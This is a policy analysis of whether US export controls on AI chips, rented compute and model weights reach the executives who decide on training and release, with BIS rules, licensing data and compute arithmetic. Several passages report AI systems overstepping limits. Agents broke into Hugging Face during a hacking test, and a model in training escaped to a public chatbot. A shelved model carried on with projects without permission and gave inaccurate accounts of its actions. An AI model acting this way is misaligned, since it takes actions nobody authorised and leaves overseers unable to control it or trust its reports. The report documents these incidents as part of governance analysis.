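# Whether controls on computing power and model weights can bind the people who run AI companies

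## Who decides on training and release, and what a control can attach to

Controls on artificial intelligence (AI) chips, rented computing power and model weights legally restrict what goes into an AI system and who may hold a copy of it. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with the model's architecture they make a working copy. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most of these controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes these regulations, which govern what US companies may send abroad.

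Export law deals mainly with sellers and shipments. AI models come from a small number of developers, the companies and institutes that train them. At each developer, a few executives and researchers decide whether to start, continue or stop a training run (the computation that produces or improves a model's weights), and later whether to release the model. A control reaches one of these decision-makers when it changes what that person decides to train or release. A strict and costly rule can still reach none of them if it constrains only chip dealers or customers.

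In autumn 2026 President Trump signed an executive order renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence", the Los Angeles Times reported in *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*. Federal documents since then use "super intelligence" or "SI" for the same technology. The prosecutor in that smuggling case used the phrase "advanced Super Intelligence technology" for servers with Nvidia chips, one type of which dates from 2022.

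### Who decides inside a developer

Under OpenAI's published policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the outcome. So in practice, chief executive Sam Altman and the executives around him make the decision.

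The framework does not list the advisory group's members, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI named Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, to chair the board committee, and Adam D'Angelo of Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, to serve on it. Altman no longer sits on the committee. It still gets much of its information from the people it oversees, since company leadership briefs it on the safety evaluations of major models.

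The framework covers both training and release, at different levels of danger. OpenAI may continue training a model with "High" capability in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement under security controls, but it promises not to deploy the model without adequate safeguards. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development and promises to halt further development until it has specified them. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human guidance.

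Release can happen in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a model moving from sandboxed research to use by employees and then by outsiders, with a safety review before each step. Its wording on who conducts the review is vague, since the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as intended) that can block a model from internal use. A law that regulates only public release would not cover those earlier steps, even though a developer can get a great deal of value from a model that only its own researchers use.

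Below the chief executive, the heads of research, compute and safety shape the choices available. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, both appear in the events of 2026. Whoever allocates the chips also influences safety, because monitoring models requires computing capacity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it).

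Stopping a run takes fewer people than starting one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an alarm system for training. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, and the company expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 20 September, a research model in training got out to a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. No regulator could expect to act that fast, but the response was slow by OpenAI's own standard if the alert was of the highest class.

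Management can also reorganize the staff who assess risks. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

Cloud providers and investors are outside the chain but can limit the choices made within it. A provider that owns the data centre can refuse capacity or deliver it late, which delays a training run but doesn't determine what the customer trains. Investors want growth, and OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, were both preparing to sell shares to the public when they disagreed publicly in August about pausing, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 2 September, Fortune (2026) described the risk that a developer that slows down too much will lose customers to a rival with a more capable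 model.

### The pauses of July to September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI suspended research-cluster runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning (RL), the stage in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, on the latest models it meant to deploy. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer.

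A second worry, about cyber capability, overlapped with the first. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it slowed the model's development, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated the model Critical and announced that it would release Astra anyway, arguing that the new safeguards had reduced the risk enough. At first, only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions.

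After the escape of 20 September, OpenAI stopped all training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environment, then closed the escape routes they found.

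During the same pause, OpenAI made its clearest decision against a release. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling the user what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests it had carried on with projects without asking permission and had given inaccurate accounts of its actions. Jain also said that OpenAI wanted a model that does not give up when a task gets hard, but that a more persistent model is more likely to do things nobody authorised. In mid-November the company still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it was holding back.

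Anthropic acted later. In mid-August it still insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, but by the end of the month it had disclosed a several-week pause in some of its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

OpenAI and Anthropic made all of these decisions without a legal order. A White House official confirmed this for the delay to Astra, telling Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman as saying that OpenAI was forced to pause its own training, but by the Hugging Face breach rather than by a legal order. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department issued a letter restricting access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

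People disagree about how reassuring this is. The case for self-restraint is that the people in charge did stop expensive work more than once, and a chip rule would not have specified when to stop. OpenAI has since proposed going further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier RL run. But the decisions to stop may not have been entirely voluntary, because the companies made them while the administration was briefing the industry on a process for evaluating models before release, which gave them a reason to look careful.

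A company can also repeal its own policy. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one developer pauses while less careful ones carry on, the world may end up less safe. That is a serious argument, and it is also a reason not to rely on company promises, because every developer can make it about the others. Some of the decision-makers seem to agree that such promises are not enough. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed. Pachocki signed it, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of its co-founders.

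Much other AI law applies once a model exists. It regulates the operator, the person or body that uses the finished system. For example, a rule might require a hospital to have a doctor check a diagnosis, or a military unit to keep a commander responsible for a strike. Such rules can indirectly discourage a developer from training a kind of model by making it harder to sell, but they don't have this effect when the developer wants the model for its own research.

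### What a control can attach to

Rules that apply earlier differ in what triggers them. The trigger matters because it largely settles who has to act.

| The control attaches to | Example | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| An item | A licence requirement for a listed type of chip | The exporter |
| A place | The same chip needs a licence for one country and none for another | The exporter |
| A use | A licence requirement when the buyer works for military intelligence | The exporter, who must find out the use |
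| A company | A letter to one firm, or a rule about firms with a parent in a given country | The firm that gets the letter, or the suppliers of the firms that the rule covers |
| A person | A limit on showing controlled technology to foreign nationals, or a duty on a chief executive | The employer, or the executive |

A licence is permission from BIS for a transaction that the regulations otherwise forbid. Whether an exporter needs one usually depends on the item's category on a BIS control list and its destination. In the smuggling case, the servers needed a licence for China but not for Malaysia or Singapore. Prosecutors allege that Greg Lui, who owns a computer firm near Los Angeles, told manufacturers that the servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, then had them shipped on to China. One purchase order covered 27 servers with Nvidia's H100 chips, for about $7.6 million.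 No court has yet tested the charges. Lui, who faces prison, trades in servers, and none of the charges against him concerns a decision to train a model.

An end-use control depends on what an item will be used for, not just on what it is or where it is going. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses one such rule, section 744.22 of the EAR, which covers military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Under such a rule, a chip that could go to a university without a licence may need one if it goes to an intelligence agency in the same city. These rules are hard to apply because the exporter has to know what the buyer intends, and the buyer can lie about it.

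BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private is-informed letter that describes the transactions covered. The letter takes effect without a public rule or advance notice, which makes it the quickest of these instruments. The June 2026 order to Anthropic took this form.

The headquarters test classifies a company by the country where it or its ultimate parent is based, wherever its chips are. A supplier applying the test must treat a Singapore firm with a parent in Beijing as Chinese, even if all the firm's servers are in Malaysia. The test closes a gap in controls based on chip location, but it also requires the supplier to find out who owns the customer.

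The deemed export rule comes closest to reaching the people inside a developer. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, even though nothing has left the United States. Citizens and lawful permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons. If a laboratory in San Francisco gives an engineer on a work visa the weights of a controlled model, that is probably a release, according to the essay in the Harvard Law Review. The unsettled question behind the June order is whether API access, in which a user queries a model over the internet without seeing its weights, is also a release. Even the deemed export rule depends on the recipient's nationality, so it can stop a developer from putting a particular engineer on a project, though the project can go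 ahead with other staff.

### The size of a training run

Some laws attach a duty to the training run itself once it passes a certain size, called a compute threshold. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and the total follows from four quantities:

$$C = N \times P \times U \times T$$

Here *C* is the total number of operations, *N* is the number of chips, *P* is the peak operations per second of one chip, *U* is the utilisation, and *T* is the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is the share of peak performance that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend time waiting for data and for one another.

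A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips, each capable of 989 trillion operations a second, has a peak of 9.89 × 10^18 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 3.96 × 10^18. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, that comes to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The cluster would pass a threshold of 10^25 FLOP after 29 days and one of 10^26 after 293.

Frontier runs are now larger than this. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra's training run used more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), a type of chip that includes the H100. If those chips were only as fast as H100s and ran for the same 90 days at the same utilisation, the total would be 3 × 10^26 operations, and newer chips would raise it.

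The formula also shows how developers can offset a control. Export rules on chips affect *N* and *P*. A developer short of chips can increase *T* instead, since half the chips running for twice as long give the same total, if the developer can wait. Better engineering raises *U*, and going from 40% to 50% adds a quarter to the run's total compute without new chips. A pause affects only *T*. Pausing the example cluster for 11 days of its 90-day run would remove about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, an eighth of the total, but the developer could recover all of it by finishing 11 days later.

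### Four questions to ask of any control

Whether a control binds the people who decide on training and release, or only those around them, depends on four questions. A control can do well on one and fail another.

1. Does the duty fall on the developer or a named person, or only on a supplier? A chip licence binds the exporter. The newer laws on frontier models do address developers, but as companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its duties in California and the European Union, assigns responsibility to OpenAI OpCo LLC for the one and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the other. It lists the officers who may propose changes to the framework, from the head of preparedness to the general counsel, and makes none of them answerable in person for a breach of the law.

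2. Can the decision-maker carry out the decision by another route? A developer that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them, and one that cannot rent at home may rent abroad. If a law forbids public release, the model may still go to work inside the company. Each detour has a price in money or delay, so the useful test is whether the price is high enough to change the decision. A control that adds a month to a run which the chief executive is determined to finish has cost the company something and left the decision where it was.

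3. Does the authority learn of it in time? OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October and disclosed the fact on 23 October, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An official who relied on public announcements would have been 22 days late, about a quarter of the length of the example run. For an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, the margin is far smaller. Nobody can recall the copies once people have them.

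4. Does a breach cost the person who decided? A fine on a company comes out of the company's funds, and a large developer may treat it as one more expense of a run. For a sense of scale, experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, and that bill went to the company. A penalty that follows an executive home, such as prosecution or a ban from the industry, is a different sort of threat. Export law can already produce it for someone like Lui, who faces a conspiracy charge over servers. An executive who approves a dangerous training run on lawfully bought chips has broken no export rule.

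## Restricting the sale of chips

US export controls on chips start with a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, which is above the main limit of 4,800. BIS also limits performance density, roughly TPP divided by the area of the chip, because otherwise a manufacturer could stay under 4,800 by selling the same computing power as several smaller chips.

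If the chip is over the limit, the seller checks the destination and then the headquarters of the buyer and its ultimate parent. If either check triggers the licence requirement, the seller applies to BIS and waits for a decision. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant can show unusual reasons. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its facts.

The seller does all of this. The developer that wants the chips sees the result as a higher price, a later delivery or a smaller order than it asked for.

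### The headquarters test and a disputed gap

On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the headquarters test applies to the foreign subsidiaries of companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5"), such as China.

People disagree about whether this was the rule in the year before the guidance. BIS introduced the test in November 2023, in section 744.23 of the EAR. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan, moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into section 742.6. That May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements. Exporters then had to work out whether the older requirement had lapsed along with the Diffusion Rule, which now contained it.

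BIS says the licensing requirement predates the Diffusion Rule. A spokesperson quoted in Tolomia (2026) said the requirements had "been in place since 2023". Critics blame the agency for the confusion. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* cites Chris McGuire, a former US official who works on chip controls, as saying that BIS opened a real gap by not enforcing the requirement. Administration officials also disagreed over whether their own decisions had let companies send Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore without licences, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

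BIS has the stronger legal argument, since it had promised only not to enforce what was new in the Diffusion Rule. But a licence requirement works only if sellers apply for licences, and BIS issued the guidance because sellers were asking whether they still had to. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), also describes the guidance as closing an ambiguity.

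Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that went through. NewsX reported in *Why US suddenly blocked Nvidia AI chips from reaching Chinese firms worldwide* that one industry source guessed the number was in the hundreds of thousands. Tom's Hardware points to a 366% rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia, but ordinary growth in data centres there could explain much of that increase.

The developers kept the chips, whatever the number. BIS allowed bona fide data-centre operators to continue using them "until further notice". In *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, the law firm Hogan Lovells interprets this permission as covering chips that arrived without a valid licence.

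### From the 2022 limits to the H200 licences

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences for chips that both calculated and exchanged data with other chips above set speeds. Nvidia responded with versions for China that calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly. A year later BIS dropped the limit on data exchange and added one on performance density, which is processing performance relative to chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,400. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, and a few months later it let sales resume.

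The larger change came in December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and calculates at the same speed, so its TPP is more than three times the limit. A rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 kept the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explained in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, including the H200 and AMD's rival chip, the MI325X, but not Blackwell.

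Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions:

- Exports must not reduce the production capacity available to US customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau must not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use.
- The Chinese buyer must follow export compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
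- Eligible H200s that enter the United States on their way to China pay a 25% tariff.

None of these conditions limits the size of a training run or the release of a model. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to the whole policy. He warned that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

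For months, few chips reached China. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Mast's committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). But in the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. It then stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to Mathur's *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026).

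In November Mast used his powers under ECRA to publish the licensing records. By 11 May, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs to Chinese-linked companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell (Broadband Breakfast, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). It was unclear how many of the approved chips had shipped (The Straits Times, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). The day after the records were released, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that no further limits on older chips were needed because the government had also restricted remote access.

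### What a Chinese developer feels

By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s. That was roughly three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters in a report carried by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. A cluster of 10,000 chips needs 1,250 such servers, so it would cost about $1.1 billion instead of $375 million. The Chinese internet companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent can probably afford the extra $750 million. Together they ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, which the export rules allow, at a total list price of over $35 billion.

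Both governments caused delays. Nvidia said that US licensing took more than half a year. Beijing then withheld approval for large imports because it did not want to depend more on US technology, and about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong, according to two of Reuters' sources. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at a deliberately low estimate of $20,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for only 120,000 of them. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stockpile as sales, or the sources' figure is too high. But if the stockpile was anywhere near 600,000 chips, US licensing was no longer the main obstacle to Chinese developers getting H200s that autumn.

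The limit on quantity probably matters most, and it varied widely between buyers. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that BIS approved everything that Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD requested, but only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips that Alibaba requested. One of Reuters' sources said that several large internet companies had each actually obtained only about 10,000 H200s.

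The formula for the size of a training run shows how large a run such numbers of chips allow. The table assumes that every chip is an H200, that utilisation is 40% and that the company uses all its chips on one run. The run sizes come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, which marks its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

| A run the size of | 10,000 chips | 75,000 chips | 950,000 chips |
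|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (4.2 × 10^24 FLOP) | 12 days | 1.6 days | 3 hours |
| GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25 FLOP) | 193 days | 26 days | 2 days |
| Grok 4 (5.0 × 10^26 FLOP) | 4 years | 195 days | 15 days |

Real runs would take longer, because the company also needs chips for its users and very large clusters are hard to keep busy. Still, an executive with 10,000 chips can approve a run the size of DeepSeek-V3.2 every couple of weeks, while one the size of Grok 4 is impractical. So a chip control can constrain a foreign decision-maker by capping the size of the runs worth considering, but it has little influence on what the developer trains below that cap.

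Chinese developers have described the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having less training compute than the leading closed models. Developers have reasons to complain, since a shortage excuses a weak model and may help them win state support. But DeepSeek's admission is more credible than a general complaint because it concerns a specific weakness in its own product.

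Training on domestic chips has been difficult. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips. The company went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. The Information reported, in a story CNA also covered, that in July 2026 Beijing was steering companies towards the same split. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference. This guidance came closer to controlling the developers' decisions than anything in the US licence conditions, because it concerned how they would use the chips.

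Chips also reach China through smuggling, which relies on false paperwork or intermediaries in a third country. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is too wide to show how well the controls work, but the median is more than the 75,000 chips that BIS later approved for Alibaba.

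China's share of the world's compute is also uncertain. In Epoch's May 2025 count of known GPU clusters, the United States had about three quarters of the total performance and China had about 15%, but the count covered only a minority of the world's clusters. It also assigned clusters to countries by location, so a cluster in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents would not count as Chinese.

### What the lag can show

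Chinese models trail by less than one would expect if chips were decisive. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on a combined index of many capability tests. Its earlier estimate was three months. The gap is somewhat larger in cyber skills. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* reported that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

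The averages leave out a lot of uncertainty. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5, which was eight months older, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi. The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests, which developers cannot prepare for, as on public benchmarks. It notes that tests can also overstate the gap, since outside companies that host open models may run them badly.

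Open-weight models are also a poor proxy for Chinese models, because OpenAI and Google publish some open-weight models and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. A developer may also finish a model months before publishing its weights, in which case part of the lag comes from the timing of the release.

Even a perfect measurement of the lag would not show its cause. Chinese developers may trail because they lack chips, or because they have less money, less data or fewer experienced researchers. Distillation, training one model on the answers of another, can shorten the lag without new chips, but it may leave weaknesses. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason why Moonshot's newer model did much worse than the leading US models at exploiting software flaws.

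The timing of changes in the lag is more informative than its size. If Kessler's statement of 14 July was accurate, the narrowing that UK AISI measured happened before H200s reached China in any quantity, so licensed H200s can't explain it. Older stocks, chips in foreign subsidiaries, rented compute and better engineering could each explain it.

### Scarcity as a brake and as a spur

Supporters of chip controls argue that scarcity limits how many large runs a developer can attempt. A frontier model depends on many experiments before the final run, and some of them fail, so a developer with compute for ten attempts can take more risks than one with compute for two. In April 2026 Mast and Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, claimed that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment had strengthened the US advantage (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairmen Crawford, Mast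 Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026). They made the claim just after a classified briefing, so outsiders cannot check the evidence.

The opposing argument is that scarcity makes developers use chips more efficiently and find substitutes. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued for months that keeping US chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Epoch's data give some support to the efficiency claim. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 on the index and Grok 4 scored 147.4, although Grok 4 used perhaps 120 times as much training compute.

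But it is hard to credit the chip controls with that efficiency. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out five months after Grok 4, and catching up with a leading model takes less compute than building it first. Training has also become more efficient everywhere. A small training run can also be a choice. OpenAI, which faces no export control at home, trained its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, close to DeepSeek's figure.

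Beijing's behaviour in 2026 is evidence against both sides of the debate over substitution. It held back H200s that Washington was willing to license, so selling more chips did not restore China's dependence on Nvidia. But years of US restrictions had given Beijing good reason to fear that dependence. A shortage can also reduce the number of large runs this year while pushing engineers to learn methods that will get more out of each chip when supplies improve.

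A shortage of chips may also lead developers to publish their models' weights. A developer without enough chips to serve its users has a reason to publish, since other companies will then run the model on their own hardware. If so, chip controls meant to hold back foreign AI encourage the one kind of release that nobody can reverse.

These export controls do not restrict a US developer training in the United States, because a chip that goes from Nvidia to a data centre in Texas is not an export. The January rule even protects such a developer's supply of chips by capping shipments to China and placing a condition on production capacity.

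### The four questions for chips

The duty falls on the exporter, including any distributor that resells the chips abroad. The Chinese buyer must meet compliance conditions to get licensed chips, but those conditions cover who may receive the chips, not what anyone trains on them. Executives at a US developer that trains its models domestically have no duty under these rules.

A Chinese developer that can't buy restricted chips can use weaker chips that need no licence, buy domestic chips, rent compute abroad or run the chips it already has for longer. These options are good enough for a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3.2. A run a hundred times larger may take so long this way that the executive gives up the plan, in which case the control does change a decision. An American executive doesn't need these alternatives, because the control doesn't stop American companies from buying the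 chips.

BIS learns of a licensed sale before it happens, which is earlier notice than most AI laws provide. But it learns only about the shipment, and the chips may run for years on projects that were not in the application. It may learn of unlicensed sales very late, as the dispute over foreign subsidiaries showed.

A seller that breaches the controls can lose its export business, and in a criminal case a person can go to prison. The developer faces less risk. After the May guidance, a bona fide operator could keep running chips that should have had a licence, and the executive who had ordered a training run on them could let it finish.

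## Restricting rented computing power

A developer can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting servers in someone else's data centre, sending its code and training data over the internet, and downloading the finished weights. A Chinese developer that rents servers in Malaysia gets its model this way while the chips stay in Malaysia.

Until November 2026, US export rules did little to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced US AI chips. As BIS tightened chip exports to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of the chips probably reached China illegally, but renting them to Chinese companies was easier than smuggling them and appeared to be legal.

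### The law before November 2026

The EAR cover the movement of goods, software and technology. BIS advised in 2009 that a company renting out computing power "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this advice as widely cited guidance for cloud computing in general.

The 2023 headquarters test made the rules less clear because it covered restricted chips exported "for an entity" based in China. The test clearly applied if a Chinese company bought chips for its own data centre in Singapore. BIS did not specify whether it also applied if a Singaporean company bought the chips and rented them to Chinese customers.

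In May 2025 BIS issued a policy statement on training AI models. It warned exporters that they might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if they knew it would use them to train models for companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Americans who helped with such training might need a licence too. But the warning was based on older controls against weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, so an exporter with no reason to suspect either purpose could still supply a data centre where a Chinese company trained a commercial chatbot.

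Representative Michael Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to the remote use of chips, and told Congress that the existing physical controls did not cover remote use, as reported in Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when WilmerHale wrote about it on 18 November. It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

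BIS had supported the bill, which suggests that it doubted whether it already had the power. It nevertheless acted without the bill, releasing an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on 16 November. The rule took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November. An interim final rule binds companies before the public has commented on it, and comments on this one are open until 19 January 2027. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. It is unusual for an agency to say this about its own rule, and WilmerHale treats the announcement as a sign that the administration was divided.

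### What the rule requires

BIS wants to make it harder for companies from embargoed countries to use US chips "to train advanced SI models" (rule quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The licence requirement itself applies to supplying chips to data centres.

Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, a seller needs a licence to send restricted chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides or will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies that the headquarters test covers. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't ignore obvious signs. BIS reviews applications case by case.

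An operator might try to stay under the limit by dividing the chips among several sites. BIS therefore counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites that pool their computing over a physical or digital connection. A Chinese developer that rents 500 H100s in Malaysia and 500 in Indonesia is over the limit if the two sites work as one cluster. If the sites share no resources or workloads, they count separately.

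A Chinese developer might also put another company's name on the contract. The limit applies to compute provided "to or for" a covered company. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS interprets this to include compute provided to a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in the training, or provides models to one. The last condition could be very broad. Suppose a Dutch company runs a chatbot on rented chips in Malaysia and a Chinese firm subscribes to it. On a literal reading, at least some of the Dutch company's compute is "for" the Chinese firm, and it isn't obvious how much.

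BIS expects the seller to obtain details of the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether people or companies based in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly own or control any customer. The National Law Review notes that, according to the rule's preamble, companies might otherwise escape the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. If the data centre refuses to answer or can't, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Without this presumption, a seller could protect itself by asking few questions.

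The duty continues after the sale. Suppose a data centre in Thailand buys chips to serve local banks and later rents computing power above the limit to a Chinese developer. BIS treats that change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", so the operator needs its own licence, even if the chips have been there for years. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that sellers must warn their buyers about this. Operators that already provide "significant" computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS did not define "significant", but WilmerHale infers that the 12 million limit is probably the measure.

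Exporters also need a licence to send restricted chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even when the data centre has no Chinese customers. This requirement does not apply if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports, so Microsoft, for example, can equip its own data centre in Malaysia without this licence. But section 744.24 has no exception for American operators, so Microsoft would need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP there to Chinese companies.

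The data-centre control has one exemption, for "commercial recommender systems", which only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. An example is the system that picks the next video in a social media feed. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, and the data centre must not provide the computing power for anything else. A Chinese video company could rent thousands of chips on these terms, but someone would have to check what the chips were running, because they could also train a language model when they weren't ranking videos.

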